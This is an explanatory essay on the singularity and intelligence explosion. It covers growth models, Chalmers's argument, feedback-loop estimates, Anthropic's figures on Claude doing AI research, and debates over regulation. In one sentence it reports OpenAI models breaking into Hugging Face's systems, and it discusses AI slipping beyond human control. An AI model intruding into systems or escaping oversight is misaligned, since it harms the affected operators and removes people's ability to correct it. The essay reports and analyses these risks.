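A 1996 argument by Yudkowsky corresponds to *a* = 1. It supposes that researchers need two years of working time to double the speed of computers. If the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the total approaches four years. In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff built a model that also included the money spent on AI. In Sandberg's example, which starts when machines reach roughly human ability, the model reaches infinity in under five years. Spending a hundredth as much delays this to about 21 years.

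No real process reaches infinity, because physical resources are finite. Machines need energy, chips take time to make, and signals cannot travel faster than light. As *I* grows, some limit that the equation leaves out becomes the main constraint, and the equation stops describing what happens. In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted past human population to a curve of this kind. It reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which their paper's title called doomsday. The curve fitted history well, but population growth fell below it after about 1970, and the date passed last month without the predicted explosion.

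The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen concluded that knowledge can only grow exponentially, but they had required from the start that it never become infinite in a finite time and never have been zero at a finite date in the past. Sandberg objects that a model need not hold for all time to be useful. An infinity in a growth model, like the one at the centre of a black hole, may only mark the point where the model stops working and another kind of growth begins. It is more practical to ask how far intelligence would rise before the equation failed. A process that levelled off at 400 would have produced something very different from one that only reached 4.

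### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

The equation assumes that machines can do AI research and improve on their makers. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that they eventually will. He considered the intelligence explosion the core meaning of "singularity". In that sense, a superhuman machine that never produced a better successor would not amount to a singularity.

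When Chalmers first gave the argument as a talk, the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he had refused to define its main terms. The published paper defines them. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

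1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each step has the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a law against the research. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them or expect a defeater.

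Chalmers gives two reasons for his first premise, that there will be AI. First, the brain is a kind of machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers reply that no computer program can match human thought, or that a simulation would not really understand anything. Chalmers answers that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer, and that intelligence in this argument means what a system can do, whether or not it understands or feels.

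The main practical objection is that such systems have been very hard to build. Chalmers conceded that every approach to AI had disappointed its early supporters. He wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Events have since weakened the objection. AI in late 2026 probably matches a typical person at most mental work, so the first premise may have come true in about half of those three decades.

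**Premise 2: AI will lead to AI+.** This depends on whether people can improve the method that produces human-level AI. Not every method qualifies. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot improve the process to produce geniuses, and a perfect simulation of a brain would be no more intelligent than the brain. Chalmers thought machine learning would qualify, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading models are products of machine learning, and the autumn's results in mathematics suggest that, at least in that field, the method does not stop working at the human level.

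A harder objection is that progress depends on hardware and experiments. Training a larger model takes more chips, and researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, so a brilliant machine might spend most of its time waiting for results. Chalmers treats a shortage of resources as a possible defeater. He notes that most feedback loops in nature run down for this reason, but he expects the available energy to last for many generations of AI+, which would probably find ways to obtain more. This reply addresses the ultimate limit better than the delay, since plentiful energy would not make an experiment finish sooner. The objection therefore makes "soon after" less certain without affecting whether AI+ is possible.

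**Premise 3: AI+ will lead to AI++.** Chalmers supports this premise with Good's reasoning, which he sets out as a mathematical induction. AI1 is the first machine more intelligent than its creator, so it can create a better machine than its creator could. That machine, AI2, can create a better one still, and so on. If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations.

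The argument depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Diminishing returns would make it false. Chalmers imagines a 10 per cent improvement that leads to one of 5 per cent, then one of 2.5 per cent. If the gains kept halving, each machine would be more intelligent than its maker, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point, which is too little for superintelligence.

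Chalmers replies that small differences in ability often have large effects. Alan Turing's mind was only somewhat better than most, but he designed a computer, which the average person does not do. A 10 per cent gain might therefore lead to a further gain of more than 10 per cent. Chalmers adds that greater speed would produce some of the same effects even if returns did diminish. The Turing example supports the thesis only weakly. It shows that a better mind can produce a far more important invention, but the thesis requires the invention to be more intelligent by a matching amount, and Turing's computer was not intelligent. The growth equation has the same gap, because nothing in the argument fixes the value of *a*.

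The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers admits that if it works on one scale, it will fail on another, such as a logarithmic scale, on which equal percentage gains become equal steps. He asks for a scale that agrees with ordinary judgements about who is more intelligent, but those judgements only rank people and don't measure how intelligent each person is.

Chalmers restates the argument in terms of particular abilities so that it does not rely on a single quantity called intelligence. An ability such as programming might increase a system's power to create systems with more of the same ability. That ability would then explode, and others would rise to the extent that they depended on it. Scientific reasoning might improve along with programming skill, while wisdom might not. Chalmers replies that a programmer without wisdom might still be able to design a wise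 machine. He leaves open how closely such abilities are linked. The models of late 2026 solve extremely hard problems but misread what their users want, which suggests that the links can be weak.

Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide not to build such systems or might prevent others from building them, and the machines might not want successors.

### Three types of intelligence explosion

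Chalmers treats the creation of each new machine as a single step. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, divides the process into three feedback loops and estimates the returns for each. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data for AI. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, doing everything from mining the raw materials to running the factories.

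The authors expect AI to take over the loops in that order, because software work needs no physical labour and gives the quickest results. In their terms, a software intelligence explosion is driven by software alone, an AI-technology explosion also needs better chips, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops.

Progress accelerates when doubling the inputs to research more than doubles its output, because the next doubling then has more than twice the resources to draw on and takes less time. This happens when *a* is greater than zero. The output here is effective compute, which is raw computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

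| Type of explosion | Main delays | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | A factor of 10^12 |
| AI-technology | Also months to produce new chips | About 75% | A factor of 10^18 |
| Full-stack | Also years to build chip factories | About 90% | A factor of 10^23 |

These probabilities assume that AI has already taken over the work, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation or war. The 50 per cent figure reflects how little is known. The central estimate for software is that doubling the thinking that goes into research yields 1.2 doublings of output, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and progress slows down at anything below 1. The historical record looks better for chips, where doubling all the inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing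 power per dollar. More thinking alone would achieve less, because those inputs included laboratories and equipment.

The full-stack estimate is the highest because it considers robots that can build robots. Twice as many robots could build twice as many more in the same time, which is enough for exponential growth, and any improvement in their design would make growth faster than exponential. This argument could fail if raw materials became much harder to extract, but the authors note that innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

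Davidson and colleagues judge it very unlikely that AI could go from human level to superintelligence within days, as some earlier writers had imagined, because training a leading model takes about three months. The scenarios they find plausible include a gradual explosion, which begins at the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as factories multiply, and a rapid one, in which software alone improves by a factor of a million or more within months. At the theoretical maximum, effective compute would double about once a day, roughly a hundred times as fast as in recent years. Yudkowsky's strong claim is closest to the rapid scenario. In the gradual one, regulators would have years to watch the process and write rules for it.

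### AI research at Anthropic

The best public figures on the software loop come from Anthropic. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

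According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Claude's share of the company's code is larger. The figure of more than 80 per cent mentioned earlier comes from the June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*. The company's August risk report gave no exact figure but described Claude as writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

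Claude has also improved at choosing what to do next, which is more central to research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that compared Claude's choices with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

All this is good evidence that a feedback loop exists, because AI does a large and growing part of the work that produces better AI. It is much weaker evidence of how strong the loop is.

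AI's share of the work doesn't directly show how much faster research goes. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a project that used to take 100 days would take 74, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, since people have to check what it does. There is no standard method for such measurements, and Anthropic used AI to rate the work of AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges this risk.

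Counting code is even less reliable. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. In a note on that figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the testing organisation METR, argued that coding tools alone must have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and some of his METR colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had argued that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

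A point raised in the discussion of Kwa's note helps to decide between them. If every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, and researchers spend half their time on other things, even instant coding can only double the output of research and code. Likewise, an eightfold rise in code would mean that coding had once filled at least seven-eighths of researchers' time, which is hard to believe because they also read, plan and interpret experiments. Much of the new code is therefore probably for work that nobody would have bothered with before. Some of it may be valuable, but we can't tell how much from the number of lines.

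Faster researchers do not necessarily mean equally fast progress either, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic estimated that to double overall progress, its staff would need a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took that to mean researchers working about 40 times as fast, and guessed that about five times as fast would be enough. These estimates put numbers on the old objection about hardware and experiments, and they differ by a factor of eight. In August 2026, according to Benzinga, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

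Even an exact measure of today's speed-up would not show whether *a* is positive, because researchers would also need to know whether each improvement in AI takes less effort than the one before. Claude's share of the work could rise from 1 per cent to 26 per cent while the remaining problems became harder just as quickly. Measured AI capability has been rising faster, but for reasons that may have little to do with self-improvement. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research until nearly two years later.

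Outsiders have had only limited success in checking the company's account. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR later gained access to a large amount of private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers cannot check that judgement. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence was ambiguous,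 and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what it meant.

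## How proponents describe the singularity

The word "proponent" covers both people who predict a singularity and people who want one. Kurzweil does both. Vinge predicted the singularity but admitted in 1993 that he might be more comfortable watching it from a thousand years away than from twenty. Yudkowsky thinks it likely and fears that it will be a disaster.

Proponents also differ on whether the singularity would be good, whether it would be dangerous, and whether people could stop or steer it. These are separate questions. Many proponents think the singularity could be both wonderful and deadly, and some think people can't prevent it but can still influence how it turns out.

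### Singularitarians and Singularity University

In 1991 Mark Plus defined a "Singularitarian" as someone who believes in the concept of a singularity, which could include a person who dreaded it. Plus was an Extropian, a member of a movement that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. The word later came to mean an activist, or "friend of the Singularity", who works to bring the event about. Yudkowsky used it in this sense in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), which describes the singularity as a non-mystical event that is possible, good for the world and worth working towards.

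Later writers loosened the word "Singularitarian" again. For Kurzweil in 2005, it meant anyone who understood the singularity and had thought about what it meant for their own life. In Transpolitica's account, Wood contrasts three attitudes: denying that the singularity raises important questions, being sure that the questions have easy answers, and the "Singularitarian Stance", a sober view of both the risks and the opportunities. Yudkowsky's activist of 2000 and Wood's sober observer are both Singularitarians, but they might want very different things from a government.

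Singularity University uses "singularity" in a much weaker sense, which does not require machines to become more intelligent than people. According to Wood, its courses use the word for the disruption that occurs when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. Such changes surprise companies because exponential growth looks slow at first. If a new product began at 1 per cent of the old one's usefulness and doubled every year, it would reach only 16 per cent after four years but overtake the old product in the seventh.

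### Hopes

Kurzweil hopes that people will merge with the superior intelligence instead of being left behind by it. His 2005 book is subtitled *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and its 2024 sequel *When We Merge with AI*. He expects nanotechnology and direct links between brains and computers to free people from "the limitations of our biological bodies and brain" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*), including death. Even so, he called the coming period neither utopian nor dystopian.

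In November 2026 Kurzweil defended the merger of humans and machines as a continuation of what people have always done. He said that thinking machines "did not come from Mars" and that building them is a way of "expanding who we are", according to Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). Kurzweil advises Subsense, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces. The human origins of AI don't show that it will serve human interests, since people also invented the weapons that have been used against them.

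The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that a merger might kill the people who choose it. She argues that after enough changes to a brain, the person who remains may be someone else, and the original person may have died without knowing it. The objection depends on what makes someone the same person over time. A gradual merger could preserve the person if memories and character are enough, but not if survival requires the same living brain.

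Yudkowsky doubts that merging people with machines will produce the first superhuman minds. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he compared it to fitting a horse with a robotic exoskeleton. Nobody could begin to do that until a century after the first cars, and a car would still be faster (Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*). According to Kahn, Musk and Altman have both described merging as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. If Yudkowsky is right, merging would come too late for that, because people would need control as soon as the machines existed.

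Altman (2025) gave a calmer account of the singularity in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence, but that life was still much less strange than one might expect. People still died of disease, and robots were not yet walking the streets. He thought that even the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, because people would still love their families and swim in lakes. *WTF is the Gentle Singularity?* ridiculed this passage and called the essay techno-utopian. As Shivam points out, Altman also distinguished the early form of self-improvement he saw from an AI system rewriting its own code without human help.

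Altman's forecast that the 2030s will be familiar fits poorly with his claim that humanity has passed the event horizon, because in Vinge's use of the metaphor nobody can see beyond that point. Altman seems to mean only that there is no way back. His evidence that the change is gentle also comes from its early stages. As the growth equation showed, a process that will later run away can at first look much like one that will not.

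The blogger Zvi makes a more basic objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thinks Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. Altman has since sounded less sure. In a podcast interview that Fortune quotes, he said he gets nervous when he hears that people think they have done enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want. He also asked whose values an AI should follow if different parts of humanity disagree.

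Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in a 2025 letter that he wanted everyone to have a "personal superintelligence" to help them reach their own goals, according to SVDaily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025). He contrasted this with rivals who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a "dole" of the output. Both plans are meant to bring abundance, but they distribute power differently. If each person had a superintelligence, decisions would stay with billions of people, whose goals would sometimes conflict, rather than with whoever ran a central one.

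Clark's hopes are mostly about science. In his Bangkok lecture he imagined every scientist supervising hundreds or thousands of expert AI systems. Asianet Newsable reported that he also presented an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which US output rises from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That would require growth of about 9 per cent a year for four years. Clark admitted that the figure sounded outlandish, and said that it assumed AI would keep improving. Report quoted him as expecting "great wealth and potentially great peril". The perils he named included biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act too fast for people to supervise.

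Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, applied the term "singularity" to their own sales figures. In August 2026 they told investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st" and that Stripe had been operating on that basis. According to Kahn, new sign-ups had risen by 50 per cent in a year, and the typical business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. An analysis of government data also found 20 per cent more one-person firms than in 2025, but almost no increase in larger ones, and attributed this to AI agents. These figures are evidence that AI is changing how people start companies, but they are weak evidence of a singularity in Vinge's sense, because tools less intelligent than their users could have the same effect.

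Other company leaders have been more cautious. Hassabis's "foothills" remark was a guess about how people will one day look back on the present, as the full sentence in *AI Radar #27* shows, and he called today's AI agents a dress rehearsal. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March that AGI had in effect already arrived, but later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week. Huang's two positions are compatible, since AGI need not lead to a singularity.

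### Dangers

Vinge described the best and worst outcomes of the singularity in his 1993 paper. At best, people would have a willing servant with a thousand times their abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. The universe would be full of "benevolent gods", and Vinge said he might wish to become one. At worst, the human race would die out. He used the phrase "golden age" for a future without a singularity, in which hardware stops improving and no machine ever wakes up. People would probably enjoy the technology they had, but there would be no further progress.

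Vinge thought there might be worse fates than extinction. A superhuman mind could still use human-level minds, much as people use animals. It might use some only to process signals, and make others so narrowly devoted to one task that people today would consider them mentally ill. The human race might therefore have successors that nobody would want to be. Vinge criticised Good for not pursuing such consequences. Good had written that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, if it were docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

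Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence sooner, because he expected it to be benevolent. Within eight months he had begun to doubt that high intelligence would make a machine kind, and he turned to designing "friendly AI". By the time of his interview with Horgan, he thought that good outcomes were possible but would not happen by default, and that they would take hard work that the people in charge might have no immediate incentive to do. He had also stopped using the word "singularity" because it had acquired too many incompatible meanings.

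Yudkowsky's main argument is that intelligence and goals are separate. Horgan suggested that superintelligent beings would be non-violent because they would realise that violence is stupid. Yudkowsky answered that an action can be stupid only in relation to a goal. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would make no error of reasoning if it turned people into paperclips. It could do so without hating anyone, because human bodies contain atoms it could use. Yudkowsky pictures all human minds as a tiny dot in an enormous space of possible minds, with "artificial intelligence" referring to everything outside the dot. Developers would have to find one of the rare points in that space that represent a machine whose goals would not lead it to harm people.

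The space of possible minds is so large that one chosen at random would probably be unlike ours. Developers train today's models on human writing and then reward them for behaving as people want, which makes a humanlike mind more likely than it would be in a random choice. How much more likely is uncertain, because a model can write like a person without sharing a person's goals. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July had been through this kind of training.

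David Brin, a science-fiction writer, proposed separate names for the good and bad outcomes in a 2004 essay that Transpolitica quotes. In a "positive singularity", society becomes wiser and more knowledgeable, ordinary people can share in the advances, and nobody has to change against their will. In a "negative singularity", technology advances just as spectacularly, but in ways that people alive today would find loathsome. A singularity could therefore be negative even if every machine worked as its designers intended. Brin's test depends on present-day values, and people have often come to accept changes that would have appalled their ancestors. He tried to allow for this by requiring only that the future not betray core values of decency too badly.

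Brin argued that neither optimists nor pessimists can prove that the outcome they expect is more likely. Yudkowsky could accept this and still think disaster more likely, because a forecast doesn't need proof. They disagree about whether people know enough about how AI systems acquire goals to favour either outcome. Neither position justifies assuming that the outcome will be good.

### Claims of inevitability

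Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage over competitors, so somebody will always take the next step, even if the law forbids it. He thought competition would also defeat attempts to build safety rules into a superhuman mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals.

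Vinge distinguished the event from its outcome. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. He thought people would still set the initial conditions and could make the outcome less hostile, though he conceded that how to do so might not be obvious. The slogan above the Institute for Ethics in AI's account of Clark's Oxford lecture, *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture with Jack Clark, Co-founder of Anthropic* (2026), makes a similar distinction: "Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not." Clark published the lecture in his newsletter with a short story about what a "positive singularity" might look like (Clark, 2026, in *Import AI 458*).

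Wood thinks people can steer the singularity only before superintelligent AI exists, and he expects it to be beyond human control afterwards. He compares connecting many AI systems to gathering nuclear material, which needs careful handling even before there is enough for a chain reaction. He therefore argues that developers should check every change in advance for explosive effects, watch for warning signs, and try to build in a "prime directive" of goodwill towards people that would override the machine's other decisions. Wood admits that this will be hard, since experts disagree about which warning signs matter and philosophers disagree about what goodwill requires.

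In November 2026, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would greatly affect the future. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He criticised a "lazy" view in his industry that superintelligence is inevitable and the only task is to make it safe. He did not want a "handover" of society to AI, and thought avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

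ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang argued AI will soon be able to automate AI research, because this research is much less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis. He thought AI still lacked specialist know-how, "plumbing and experimentation", but no longer lacked intelligence. These gaps may be large. Unlike a mathematical proof, AI research depends on experiments, so the gaps could be a reason to expect a slower intelligence explosion.

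Wang's follow-up post suggests that superintelligence can be arriving without being inevitable, because the industry is on a path that leads to it but its leaders could choose another. On that reading, his objection to talk of inevitability has some force, because companies that believe their rivals will build superintelligence anyway have a reason to build it first.

Wang offered few details about the alternative. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should step in, according to Common Dreams. In the follow-up post, Wang did mention that Zuckerberg had asked all AI companies, including Meta, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement. That is a real alternative, but Meta would probably give up less than its rivals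 because its models trail theirs.

Marcus rejects the idea that events are already out of control. He wrote in July that people can still shut AI systems down if they want to, and that greed is the main reason they don't. This is a good reply to anyone who says control is already lost. It is less effective against Vinge, who thought people would be unwilling, rather than unable, to stop.

### The comparison with religion

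People who call the singularity "the Rapture for nerds" are mocking it as a religious prophecy in technical language. Kurzweil's version does resemble one in that it includes a coming transformation, a date and an escape from death. Kurzweil answers that he relies on data about the long exponential growth of computing. Those data support his trend lines better than his hopes, because growth in computing power doesn't show that the result will be good.

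Hughes made a more careful version of the charge in his 2007 talk. Having studied religious and political history, he thought the movement was strongly influenced by millennialism, the belief that a sudden transformation will soon remake the world. He argued that such beliefs bias people's judgement, though he also saw some value in them. His own utopian hopes made him want to improve the world, and his apocalyptic fears made him work for arms control. Singularitarians would admit, if he pressed them, that the singularity might destroy humanity, but they still wanted to go "full speed ahead" because they assumed somebody would make the machine friendly first. He compared the AI they expected to Jesus descending with a host of angels.

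Hughes contrasted this with how people deal with nuclear war. In his view, someone who is certain that a nuclear war is coming has an apocalyptic bias, while someone who thinks it possible and works on diplomacy and arms control to make it less likely is taking part in what he called "serious engagement". He wanted the same attitude to AI, instead of trust in a few programmers to solve all the world's problems. Although he criticized how people prepare for the singularity, he thought advanced AI both likely and dangerous, and ended the talk by saying that a good singularity was possible.

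Horgan called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts from problems such as war and climate change. When he asked why this view was wrong, Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by "psychoanalyzing people". Yudkowsky argued that whether self-improving AI advances rapidly or stalls depends on facts about algorithms. Some people would be escapist in either case, so their escapism is poor evidence about which will happen. He said one has to look inside the closet to find out whether it contains goblins, however childish the belief may seem. He suggested looking at chess programs, which kept improving with further investment after they had passed the best human players.

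Yudkowsky's reply applies equally to proponents. Wood attributes denial of the singularity partly to impulses in human psychology, but a sceptic's wish for an ordinary future is not evidence that the singularity will happen. Fear can distort judgement as much as hope does, so a millennialist bias could make people overestimate the danger as well as the benefits.

Motives matter when people have to take a forecaster's word for something. They don't matter for the Riemann proof, because a computer can check every line of it, whatever Alpöge hoped to find. Altman predicted in an interview that the singularity will be "hugely positive" and said that he had been waiting for it his whole life. That doesn't make him wrong, but since nobody can yet check his prediction, it is a reason to give his confidence less weight.

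## The argument that regulation is futile or harmful

People who expect the singularity have given two main reasons for opposing limits on the research that leads to it. The first is that limits will fail because developers who ignore them will overtake those who obey. The second is that effective limits would do too much harm, because the technology could cure diseases and each year of delay would mean more deaths. The two arguments need different evidence, and they partly conflict, since limits that don't delay the technology can't cause deaths through delay. A critic who uses both against the same rule has to show that it would slow useful work without slowing dangerous work.

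### Vinge's argument that bans will fail

The best-known version of the futility argument is the claim in Vinge's 1993 paper that competition will defeat any ban. Vinge thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that a ban would only change who brings about the singularity.

A ban on AI would also leave open Vinge's other routes to a superhuman mind, which developers might follow without realising it. A government would have to restrict much of computing and some of medicine to block every route. This objection would be stronger if the other routes were close to succeeding, but in 2026 nearly all the progress comes from AI.

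It is hard to defend Vinge's claim that progress towards the singularity would continue even if every government were deeply afraid of it. If they were all that afraid, none would race towards it for military advantage. Only a company or private group would break a ban, and it would have to defy every government at once.

The argument also assumes that whoever builds a superhuman machine first will benefit from it, yet Vinge himself denied that such a machine would be anyone's tool. In a simple game-theory model, two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, and each scores the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If the winner benefits, racing alone scores 4, holding back together 3, racing together 2 and holding back alone 1. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. But if both believe that any race will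 end with a machine nobody controls, every outcome that involves racing scores 1, and neither can gain by breaking an agreement to hold back.

Even countries that believed this might keep going, because they advance one step at a time. Each step before the singularity may be useful and controllable, and nobody knows in advance which will be the last safe one.

Vinge accepted that people can influence how the singularity turns out, so a law that could not prevent it might still affect who brings it about and what precautions they take. His argument therefore counts mainly against bans and gives little reason to oppose laws requiring disclosure or testing. It does count against safety rules that make a system much less capable than its rivals.

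### The number of developers

A ban works only if everyone who could do the research obeys it, which is more likely with a few developers than with many. If each developer independently had a 5 per cent chance of defying a ban, the chance that all would obey would be 86 per cent with three developers, 60 per cent with ten, and less than 1 per cent with a hundred. In late 2026 only a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable AI.

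However, one company's refusal to stop gives the others a reason to continue. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in 2026, described the companies as trapped in a race, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. He said that even developers who worry about the technology are afraid to slow down in case their rivals forge ahead. This supports Vinge's premise about competition, but it can also be an argument for regulation, because a law that bound every company in a country would free each of them from the fear of losing to the others.

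Competition between countries is harder to remove, because no single legislature can bind them all. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Trump's Uninformed Blundering About the AI Slowdown Could Literally Threaten Humankind's Future* that in September the president opposed a slowdown because he wanted to beat China. That month, US House Speaker Mike Johnson refused to call emergency sessions on AI rules. He said that hasty measures could harm national security, according to Vesti.bg's *Бил Гейтс с мрачно предупреждение* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. Amodei, by contrast, wanted global rules and cooperation with China.

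Even without an agreement, a country that is ahead can pause for a while without falling behind. If its developers had a six-month lead, a six-month pause would at worst erase it. They might lose less than that, because followers make some of their progress by copying the leader. Vinge's premise holds for a long ban that rivals ignore, but not for every pause.

### Detecting violations

*DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) describes a November 2026 conference panel at which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced AI. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

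The surveillance needed to enforce a ban depends on what inspectors have to find. Research on an ordinary computer leaves few outward signs, whereas a nuclear test releases radioactivity that other countries can measure. Training a leading AI model falls between the two. It takes huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments could therefore track chips and inspect a limited number of large buildings without reading everyone's email. The United States already restricts exports of such chips, a policy that Anthropic and other safety advocates have supported, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026).

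Falling prices will make this kind of monitoring harder. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), Kurzweil calculated that the same money bought 75 quadrillion times as much computation as in 1939, a doubling about every year and a half. If the trend continued, computing that costs $1 billion today would cost about $10 million in ten years, and better software would reduce the amount of computing needed. To prevent dangerous training, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, which would strengthen Hodak's objection.

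Laws might also arrive too late to work, even if everyone obeyed them. Amodei wrote that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. He thought the preparatory measures safety advocates had sought so far were not enough, but he did not conclude that legislation was pointless.

Governments can act faster when they use powers they already have. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its model Claude Fable. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, criticised the motives and execution but welcomed the precedent because it proved that a government could halt a model. He admitted that the action took no account of China or any treaty. The action therefore does not answer Vinge's main claim, since developers in other countries could continue.

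### Arms treaties and other precedents

States have given up dangerous technologies before. The United States ended its biological weapons programme unilaterally, and treaties of 1972 and 1993 ban biological and chemical weapons. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted similar limits on other technologies, explained the American decision as self-interest. These weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so the country was safer not inventing them. The same reasoning could apply to a country that leads in AI, if rivals or criminals can steal what it builds.

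The biological weapons treaty has no inspection system, and it did not stop the Soviet Union, which signed it while secretly running a large weapons programme that lasted into the early 1990s. But the programme did not allow the Soviet Union to overtake the countries that obeyed the treaty, although Vinge's argument suggests it would have.

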